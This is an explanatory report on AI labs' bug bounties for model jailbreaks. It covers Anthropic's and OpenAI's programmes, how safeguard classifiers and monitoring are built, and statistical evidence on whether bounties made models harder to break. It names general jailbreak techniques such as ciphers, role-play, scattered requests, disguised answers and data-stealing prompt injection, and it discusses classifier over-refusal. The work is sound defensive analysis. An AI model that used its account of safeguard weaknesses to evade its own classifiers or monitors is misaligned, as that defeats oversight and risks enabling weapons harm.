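# Bug bounties for AI model outputs: what labs gain, what they pay, and whether rivals benefit

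## What is a bug bounty for model outputs?

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report in its products. The practice is common in computer security. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) gives the usual reasons: outsiders catch bugs that the company missed, and payment encourages hackers to report bugs instead of exploiting them. Some AI companies ("labs") now make the same offer for a newer kind of flaw, a repeatable way to make an AI system produce output that its developer's policy forbids. Their main worry is output that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

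Bug bounties for model outputs are recent. In August 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a bounty for ways around its models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier, invitation-only scheme that already paid for reports of model safety issues, so Axios slightly overstated the case when it wrote that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now runs bounties of this kind too.

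In a bug bounty for ordinary software, a researcher might notice that an online shop shows each receipt at a web address ending in the order number, and that changing the number brings up a stranger's receipt. She reports how to reproduce the problem. An engineer confirms it, pays her, and adds a few lines of code that check who is requesting the receipt, so the trick no longer works for anyone. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, calls these stages discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, and remediation.

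Anthropic's bounty for its own software works this way. Under the May 2026 policy, Anthropic requires steps that its staff can reproduce, pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. The policy excludes jailbreaks and all other issues with the content of Claude's answers, and gives a separate address for reporting them. These issues need different handling, partly because of how a lab controls what its model outputs.

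### The layers a request passes through

The first layer is the model's own training, in which the lab teaches it to decline certain requests, such as a user asking Claude how to produce a chemical weapon. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and jailbreaks often work when refusal training is the only safeguard. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which a Claude model with no other protection blocked only 14% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts.

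So labs add safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that read prompts or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. To build one, Anthropic lists the kinds of content it permits and forbids (it permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, for example), has Claude generate many examples of each, and trains the classifier on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's announcement, describes a design in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway. With both classifiers, the share of those 10,000 prompts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic generated the prompts itself, so the figure better indicates how the classifiers handle a fixed set of attacks than how they handle a person who keeps adapting.

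A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the lab chooses the score at which to block it. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold so that it blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless. This causes over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests by mistake. Sharma and colleagues tested an early prototype that no lab could have sold, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

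Anthropic backs up its blocking classifiers by monitoring use. It runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for successful and attempted jailbreaks, and staff can look into users who repeatedly trigger the blocks. This monitoring can't stop the first forbidden answer, but it can shorten the time a jailbreak stays useful. Anthropic also exempts some users from the blocks entirely, after vetting each one by hand.

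Sharma and colleagues compare the arrangement to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which each slice covers the holes in the next. To get past every layer, a jailbreak must phrase the request so that the model will answer it, and both the prompt and the answer must look harmless to a second system that takes no part in the conversation.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a puzzle magazine has a chatbot that may give hints but must never reveal a solution. One reader finds that if she works 7 across into a question about garden birds, the chatbot names the bird. This is a narrow jailbreak, because it depends on that clue having a bird for its answer and gets her no other solution in the magazine. Another reader finds an opening message that gets the chatbot to reveal the solution to almost any crossword, sudoku or riddle he asks about. This is a universal jailbreak, which works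 across most forbidden requests in a domain.

Labs care most about universal jailbreaks, and Sharma and colleagues explain why with the example of a novice who wants to carry out a long and dangerous technical process. He can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so he needs reliable answers, detailed enough to act on, for nearly every step. They use a simple model of a process with $N$ steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The 60% comes from their most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Independence is doubtful, since a jailbreak that works on one step will probably work on similar ones, and the paper offers the model only as an illustration. But it shows why a collection of narrow jailbreaks may be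 much less useful to an attacker than one universal jailbreak.

No programme can try every harmful request, so each one defines a "universal" jailbreak by a fixed list of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that answered all five biology questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. Sharma and colleagues used ten questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up to that work by the same company, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used eight and counted any attack that answered more than five as a high-risk vulnerability. So a claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak means something slightly different in each programme.

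### How these flaws differ from software flaws

The shop's website showed the stranger's receipt every time, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may bring a refusal on one try and a forbidden answer on the next. One bad output may be a fluke, which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) illustrates with a spam filter. Everybody expects a filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may change little. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. The paper makes an exception for incidents so unacceptable to the developer that a single one counts as a flaw.

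Bug bounty programmes ask for problems that can be repeated. OpenAI (2026) has a public bounty that covers prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's interest. A report of such an attack qualifies only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold is a sensible filter for reports but a poor measure of danger, because an attacker who can try a thousand times can succeed with a much lower success rate.

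People may also disagree about whether an output did any harm. Everyone at the shop agrees that strangers shouldn't see each other's receipts. With a model, people can agree on exactly what it produced and still disagree about whether it matters, as happened in June 2026 with Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone for more than two weeks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. It says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, and that the work was routine for people who defend software. Anthropic had an obvious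 interest in that conclusion, but the comparison with weaker models is the right sort of evidence, and other people can repeat it. Earlier that month, Anthropic had also disputed a hacker's claim to have broken the model shortly after its launch, saying it was no real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Software security has a common scale for the severity of a flaw, but AI labs don't. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of one for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could get hold of it. In one worked example, a jailbreak that made a model discover the software vulnerability Log4Shell when it became public in December 2021 would have been serious. A jailbreak that makes a model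 find it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it, even though the model's output is essentially the same.

The repair is different too. The shop's engineer could point to the place in the code where the check was missing. With a jailbreak there is usually no such place, because it exploits behaviour that a model or classifier learned from examples. Cattell and colleagues list the remedies as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new variant.

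### One report, from application to retest

The bounty that Anthropic announced in August 2024 is the best documented, because Sharma and colleagues describe in detail how it worked. Applicants answered open-ended questions, and a Claude model graded their answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all of them from a pool of about 800 applicants. Newer programmes also begin with an application, and both Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and OpenAI's (2026) ongoing biology programme require a non-disclosure agreement.

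After joining the programme, she received the ten target questions, a description of how the safeguards worked, and access to the guarded model. Her task was red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws before others do. When she had a result, she reported it through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. The report contained the model's answers, a plain version of any disguised answer, and the ID number of each message, so that Anthropic could look up the exchange in its records.

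The next step was triage, which involved checking, grading and de-duplicating the incoming reports. Of the programme's 113 reports, 28 were excluded, most because they did not apply or attacked the wrong subject. For the rest, HackerOne's staff used Claude to grade each answer against a rubric. Anthropic had made the rubrics by asking a model without safety training the same questions and listing the key facts its answers shared. A submitted answer passed if it scored at least half as much as that model's average answer. For example, if the model's answers typically contained ten of the listed facts, a submitted answer needed at least five.

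Graders have to check an answer's details because a jailbreak can get the model to answer but make the answer less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues ran two attacks that rely on disguise on a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. But rubrics can give too much credit. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring reports had earned points for length or for harmless rewordings of the question, and contained less useful help than their scores implied.

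The researcher then learned which of her answers had passed and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once. If at least two had passed, Anthropic retrieved the logged exchanges and graded them again to verify the result. Checking a report can also show what needs fixing. Anthropic traced what looked like a universal jailbreak to a mistake in how it had installed the system, which let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer, so retraining the classifier would not have helped.

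Payment depended on how many questions she had answered, up to $15,000, a ceiling that current programmes have raised. Nobody answered all ten.

The lab can then fix the weakness by adding examples of the new technique to a classifier's training data or by changing the system's design. Further testing of Anthropic's classifiers revealed two vulnerability patterns, each behind many individual jailbreaks. Some attacks scattered a request in pieces through harmless material, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt, and they tested the new system and its successors in further rounds of paid attacks. In one round, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Expert testers outside the bounty did break that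 version, using automated tools and considerable effort, so a system can still be vulnerable after a retest finds no such jailbreak.

Anthropic's current terms forbid participants to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without its consent, even after the company has fixed it. Its software bounty, by contrast, leaves researchers free to report similar flaws to other organisations. The lab that paid for a jailbreak through one of these model programmes therefore largely decides whether other labs hear about it. That lab spends money and staff time to avoid harm and embarrassment. Its rivals may also benefit from a finding they did not pay for, and this spillover depends on whether their models share the weakness and whether anyone tells them.

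## Which labs pay for these flaws, and on what terms?

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be the only leading labs with a standing offer to pay for jailbreaks. Both now limit the offer to universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological threats. Google and SpaceXAI accept jailbreak reports but pay only for flaws that look more like conventional security problems.

### OpenAI

OpenAI at first refused to pay for jailbreaks. Its first bounty, opened in April 2023, offered $200 to $20,000 for flaws in its software. A day later, OpenAI had accepted 14 reports and was paying $1,287.50 on average, according to Fortune (2023), though most rewards were between $200 and $300. In its rules as of July 2024, OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked people to report them on a separate form.

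In July 2025 OpenAI made an exception for biological risks, with a private bounty for jailbreaks of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. In August, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. In the next round, for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI kept the $25,000 prize but cut the questions to five, dropped the prize for using several prompts, and tested the model only in Codex Desktop, its programming app.

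In July 2026 OpenAI turned that round into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds this agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. GPT-5.6 became the only model in scope at the end of July. OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes, so outsiders can't be sure which models the programme covers now.

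OpenAI also has a public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, which it opened in March 2026 mainly for the misuse of agents (AI systems that take actions for a user). It pays for reports of attacks such as hidden instructions on a web page that make ChatGPT's browsing agent send the user's private data to a stranger. It also pays for ways to extract proprietary information about a model's reasoning or to evade account bans. It doesn't pay for general jailbreaks, though the examples it gives are minor, such as making a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. A researcher with a serious jailbreak outside biology would have to rely on a clause that lets OpenAI pay, case by case, for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

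The public programme pays up to $7,500. SecurityWeek reports that the top reward is for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with recommended fixes. Typical rewards seem to be far lower. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six rewards in total and found that recent ones averaged $250, the minimum. Its author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, but also suggested that too few people knew of the programme or that OpenAI was reading its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

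### Anthropic

Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks for longer, and it has raised its maximum reward while narrowing the range of threats covered. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas that included CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic announced the next round in May 2025 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. That round paid up to $25,000 and tested classifiers that dealt only with CBRN weapons. The current programme pays up to $35,000 and covers only biological threats.

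Anthropic's program accepts applications at any time. Participants get free access to its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect the public version. Anthropic offers a reward for each novel universal jailbreak, and the amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. In its GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, OpenAI promised its main prize only for the first universal jailbreak, so researchers who found later ones could receive only a discretionary award.

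Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They must keep secret the jailbreaks, the test questions, the details of the classifiers and models, and the names of other participants, but Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. These terms affect researchers who want to publish and other labs that might have the same weakness.

People outside the programme can report universal biological jailbreaks through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. According to the Forum post, when Anthropic first offered such a form in May 2025, it promised to reply to successful submissions within seven days but did not promise payment.

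In July 2026, Anthropic opened another channel on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* calls it a bug bounty, but Anthropic mentions no reward in its announcement. This is strange because Anthropic's 2024 offer covered cybersecurity, and the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline in June was of this type.

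The two labs' current channels compare as follows.

| Channel | Scope | Top reward | Who may take part | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $50,000 | Approved applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agent misuse, prompt injection, leaks of proprietary information, account abuse | $7,500 | The public | No agreement mentioned at launch |
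| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $35,000 | Approved applicants | Non-disclosure agreement, which also covers fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak channel | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | None mentioned at launch | Security researchers | No agreement mentioned at launch |

### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs

Google set up a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. The programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, although Google encourages people to report them anyway, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The top reward is $20,000, or $30,000 after multipliers, and Google had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports under the previous programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with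 $30,000 Top Reward*.

Google doesn't pay for prompt injection itself, but it does pay for some of the results. In the Forum post's example, an attacker sends someone a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's AI assistant do things the recipient never intended. A jailbreak for weapons information has no result of this kind, because the user makes only their own assistant misbehave.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, checked seven labs for bounties on universal jailbreaks and listed one only at Anthropic. It described Meta's bounties as limited to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data, and found nothing at DeepSeek, Zhipu or xAI. OpenAI's entry went out of date that same month, when the company announced its ChatGPT Agent bounty. The comparison didn't cover Alibaba or Moonshot, two other leading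 Chinese labs.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, does have a bounty, but for security flaws. In the version of its rules from February 2026, xAI offered $250 to $20,000 depending on security impact, and told people with jailbreaks or prompt injections to email its safety team. It gave no reason for the split. However, it also excluded flaws that don't affect its users or employees, such as "self-exploitation", and a company could easily put a jailbreak under that heading.

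### What other AI companies accept

The broadest evidence comes from Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 companies with substantial AI products from lists by the market research firm Gartner, then searched company websites, bounty platforms and the wider web for each company's rules on reporting flaws. They found documents for 168 companies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. They divided the relevant text from these 48 into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the sorting, two of the researchers separately sorted the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also used archived copies to trace 205 changes to the policies since 2018.

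About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, while 36% had no public way to report a flaw at all. Companies that provide AI models were the most likely to mention AI flaws, but only 48% of them did so. Whether a company accepted a flaw depended heavily on its type:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
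| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies most readily accept reports of AI flaws when they can describe the harm as an ordinary security problem, such as a stranger reading a customer's data. But when Piao and colleagues compared company policies with a database of AI incidents, they found that content problems, such as toxic or false output, made up 41% of incidents, while only 5% of companies accepted reports of them. They caution that the database probably overrepresents incidents that attract attention, because it relies on news reports and public submissions.

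Three out of eleven doesn't mean that 27% of AI labs pay for jailbreaks. The sample is small, and the companies that mention jailbreaks include makers of workplace software such as Atlassian. The researchers also couldn't examine private programmes, through which OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for jailbreaks. Their data end in August 2025, and they list OpenAI among the companies that direct AI issues to an unpaid channel.

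The study gives only partial answers about Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI flaws and changed its rules on them more often than any other company, mostly to refine its rewards. Piao and colleagues place it among the nine companies that most actively encourage AI reports, but that group also includes Google, which doesn't pay for jailbreaks. Amazon covers AI flaws in its ordinary policy and excludes problems such as hallucination because it sees "no clear application security impact". The Chinese company Huawei had a policy that didn't mention AI flaws.

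### Are jailbreaks unsuited to bounties?

Companies that exclude jailbreaks and similar problems give several reasons. Meta says some AI issues "cannot consistently be reproduced", which is a reason to set a reproducibility threshold, as OpenAI does for prompt injection. Google's reasons apply even to jailbreaks that can be reproduced. Piao and colleagues quote it as saying that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

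The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session doesn't apply to the jailbreaks that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for. Those concern biological weapons, where the user is the source of the danger and the possible victims are people who have never used the product. The argument makes sense in computer security, where the usual victim is another customer, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot hasn't broken into anyone else's account.

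Companies pay for individual bugs in web browsers and operating systems even though nobody expects to remove them all, so the lack of full mitigation alone is not a reason to refuse to pay for flaws in AI models.

Google argues more convincingly that problems with a model's content need long-term work across several disciplines. A bounty is meant to bring a quick payment and a specific repair, so it is a poor fit for a report that will become one data point in a research project. OpenAI gave much the same reason in its old rules.

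A lab can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, because it can retrain a classifier without changing the model. With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic's new classifier dealt with the Amazon researchers' technique, and the model was back in use after 19 days. Anthropic also seems to regard slow repairs as unusual. Under its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, staff may raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a fundamental capability "that will take a long time to patch". That rule would be odd if most jailbreaks took a long time to patch, though it implies that some do.

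This reply is limited because the Fable 5 classifier has proved effective against only one technique, and it also refuses some harmless requests. Anthropic had to redesign its classifiers after earlier attacks that scattered or disguised forbidden material, and that redesign is closer to the long-term work Google describes.

Google's argument is a good one against paying for every jailbreak on every subject. A lab that did so would receive huge numbers of reports about rude, biased or mistaken answers. People would often disagree about the harm, and most of the problems would have no obvious fix. The argument is much weaker against paying only for universal jailbreaks in one dangerous domain, where the lab can write its test questions in advance and already has a classifier to improve. OpenAI now makes roughly this distinction, paying for universal jailbreaks in biology but still excluding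 general ones.

### How the rewards compare with those for software flaws

OpenAI raised its rates for software flaws in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

A universal biological jailbreak earns $50,000, which is more than most critical software flaws earn and half the base reward for an exceptional one. Rewards for agent misuse and prompt injection are capped at $7,500, a quarter of the base cap for ordinary critical flaws. This is a little surprising, because a prompt injection that steals a user's data does the same damage as a software flaw that steals it.

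The maximum rewards probably make jailbreak work look better paid than it is. OpenAI pays for software flaws of medium severity as well as critical ones, multiplies the reward for high-quality reports, and gives larger bonuses to researchers in the higher tiers of a loyalty scheme. In the GPT-5.5 round, a jailbreak researcher needed one prompt that worked on all five questions to win the $50,000 prize, and awards for partial success were at OpenAI's discretion. If she thought she had a 2% chance of winning, her expected reward, excluding partial awards, would be $1,000 for what might be weeks of work.

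OpenAI pays no more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaw. Piao and colleagues found the same in all 33 bounties they identified with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale for AI and conventional flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

Researchers can also earn money from organisations that didn't build the model. Mozilla's bounty program, 0DIN, covers models from several developers. It pays $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), according to its *Program Scope*. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading labs' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming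 contest*).

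## Do bounties make models harder to break?

Anthropic's safeguards have probably become harder to break since the company began paying people to attack them, but it is much less clear that the bounties are the reason. Nearly all the published evidence comes from Anthropic itself, though the company has given enough detail for outsiders to check some of its conclusions.

### The first classifier bounty

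Anthropic's first bounty for its safeguard classifiers tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people, including university professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them took an active part, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants submitted 113 reports over two months, and none of the reports answered all ten target questions.

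The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of that range. The estimate relies on hours that 69 participants reported in a survey, so it is too high if they exaggerated.

The prototype's results depend on how much detail counts as an answer. The pass mark was half the detail of an unguarded model's average answer, and nine reports reached it on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

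The results also depended on the choice of questions. Four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so a lab could make the same safeguards look much better or worse by choosing different questions. The researchers recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

Many of the best-scoring reports earned their points through length or harmless rewording, so they exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers. For example, a rubric for restoring an old gramophone might give points for details such as the right oil, solvent and spring. A long general essay on looking after old machines could mention half of these details without explaining how to restore the gramophone.

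Sharma and colleagues also gave a random 10% sample of the programme's queries to a model with no safety training. Only about 16% produced a passing answer. They think the figure is low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. The share fell to about 14% with ordinary safety training, 2% after adding a classifier on prompts, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

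So most of the queries made during the reported hours would not have counted as successful jailbreaks on any model. This weakens the evidence for the classifiers, which faced fewer real attacks than the totals suggest. But participants may have switched to rewording their queries because direct attacks kept failing. None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers.

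The rules also gave participants little reason to continue once an answer had half as much detail as the unguarded model's, so they might have found stronger attacks under different rules. But Anthropic told them which answers had passed, and a real attacker without expertise wouldn't have that help.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week, and one team found a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. The demonstration had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counts 339 participants who passed at least one level, and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, including the winning team, did so in the last two. Another of the four found a nearly universal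 jailbreak, but had to feed the model parts of the answer to pass the last level. The most successful attacks used ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection.

The bounty and the demonstration took roughly similar effort but had opposite results. The bounty's prototype was too strict for ordinary use, which probably made it harder to break. The demonstration also graded answers automatically, so participants could quickly see whether a change to an attack had helped. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, and the successes came on the sixth and seventh. The money may have helped, but participants had also had more time by then.

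Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. It points out that on a live product, staff could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated the classifiers in response. Anthropic estimates that the automatic grader's mistakes affected the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later said that a "bug bounty program" for the original classifiers produced one universal jailbreak. The phrase probably refers to the demonstration, because Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreak in the bounty itself.

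### How the attacks changed the design

In the original design, the classifier that checks answers does not receive the prompt. After each token, it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, which is hard to do if the prompt has set up code words.

Cunningham and colleagues instead built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in batches alongside the prompt that defines the code words. It also makes requests scattered in pieces easier to detect, because the model often puts the pieces back together as it begins to answer.

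Checking everything this way takes a lot of compute, so the researchers next built a two-stage system. A smaller classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because a flag leads only to a second check, not a refusal.

In the version that Anthropic calls production-grade, the first check is a probe. This is a simple formula applied to the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads and writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

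$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a score that rises with the likelihood of harm, and the system blocks the exchange if the final score is high enough. Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. When the researchers ranked attempted jailbreaks by score, the rankings from the probe and the classifier agreed less than the rankings from two ordinary classifiers did.

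Each conversation used to train the probe has a single label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful conversation may start innocently. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the points that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that it wouldn't flag a whole conversation because of one odd word.

The contribution of Anthropic's bounties to this redesign is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues credit "additional testing" with uncovering the two kinds of attack, but don't say who did it. British and American government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system.

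Paid attackers help most clearly by supplying data. To compare designs, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, and kept only those by people whose attacks were never used to train a classifier. This implies that other people's attacks were used for training. The researchers also set the small classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming records. Bounty participants probably supplied much of this data, although the paper doesn't separate their attacks from other testers'.

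### Did the later systems do better?

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of its classifiers. The high-risk flaws below are attacks that met the pass mark of half the detail on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per thousand queries | Universal jailbreaks found by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
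| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None at full detail |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

The production system had a 73% lower rate of high-risk flaws than the separate classifiers. All four systems refused less than 0.1% of real requests, so the later ones didn't improve just by blocking more requests.

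The counts are very small, however. Participants found 14 high-risk flaws in the separate classifiers and the production system combined, using 893,000 queries. The production system received 22% of those queries, so if both systems were equally easy to break, it would have had about three of the flaws on average. The chance that it would have had one or none is

$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

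This is the p-value of a one-sided exact test, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the production system's flaw rate to the older system's runs from less than 0.01 to about 1.8. The data are therefore consistent with a huge improvement, but also with a production system that is nearly twice as easy to break as the older one.

The evidence looks stronger when the three systems that check prompts and answers together are grouped. They had eight high-risk flaws in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.045. But this is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it depends on a grouping chosen after the results were known. Both tests also assume that flaws turn up independently, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest if one skilled person found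 several of them. Checking prompts and answers together is probably an improvement, but the figures give almost no reason to think the production system is harder to break than the two-stage system.

Participants also reported how long each attack took, but the times are inconclusive. The four universal jailbreaks of the separate classifiers took 27 hours on average, and the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. But high-risk flaws in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the production system took 30.

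Anthropic also changed the test between rounds. The classifiers protected three different Claude models. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. It also raised the pay for universal jailbreaks and lowered it for narrower ones. The practice material probably helped people break the later systems, which would hide some of the improvement. The new pay could have exaggerated the improvement, because participants had less reason to report an attack that worked on only six questions.

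The separate classifiers and the exchange classifier were used with different models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. Their argument is plausible, but it doesn't address the later changes in questions and pay.

Even if it were certain that the models had become harder to break, that wouldn't prove bounties were the cause. No round had a comparison group without a bounty, and Anthropic was making other improvements at the same time, such as building the later classifiers from a newer Claude model. A fair test would be to train two otherwise identical classifiers, one with bounty participants' attacks in its training data and one without, and then have new people attack both.

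### What an empty result can show

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of the production system. If that system had been exactly as easy to break as the separate classifiers, the result would not have been very surprising. Participants found four universal jailbreaks of the separate classifiers in 695,000 queries, or about one in 174,000. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 198,000 queries is

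$$e^{-198/174} \approx 0.32$$

So even if the new system were no better than the old one, testers would find no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. To bring this chance below 5%, Anthropic would have needed about 520,000 queries without a universal jailbreak.

The two-stage system received more queries than that, yet it was the version that experts outside the bounty broke with universal jailbreaks. The calculation above covers only attackers with the participants' skills, tools and motives, so a larger bounty with the same kind of people wouldn't fix the problem. Cunningham and colleagues also use a stricter standard for a successful attack on the two-stage system, which must get answers to every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. No attack met that standard, but someone in the bounty may have gotten less detailed answers to all eight questions.

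If a bounty turns up no jailbreaks, that shows only that a particular group of people, with the access they had, failed to find one in the hours they spent trying. This is useful to know, because most people who might misuse a chatbot are probably less skilled at jailbreaking than bounty participants. But it is weak evidence that the model would withstand a well-funded group that can automate its attacks.

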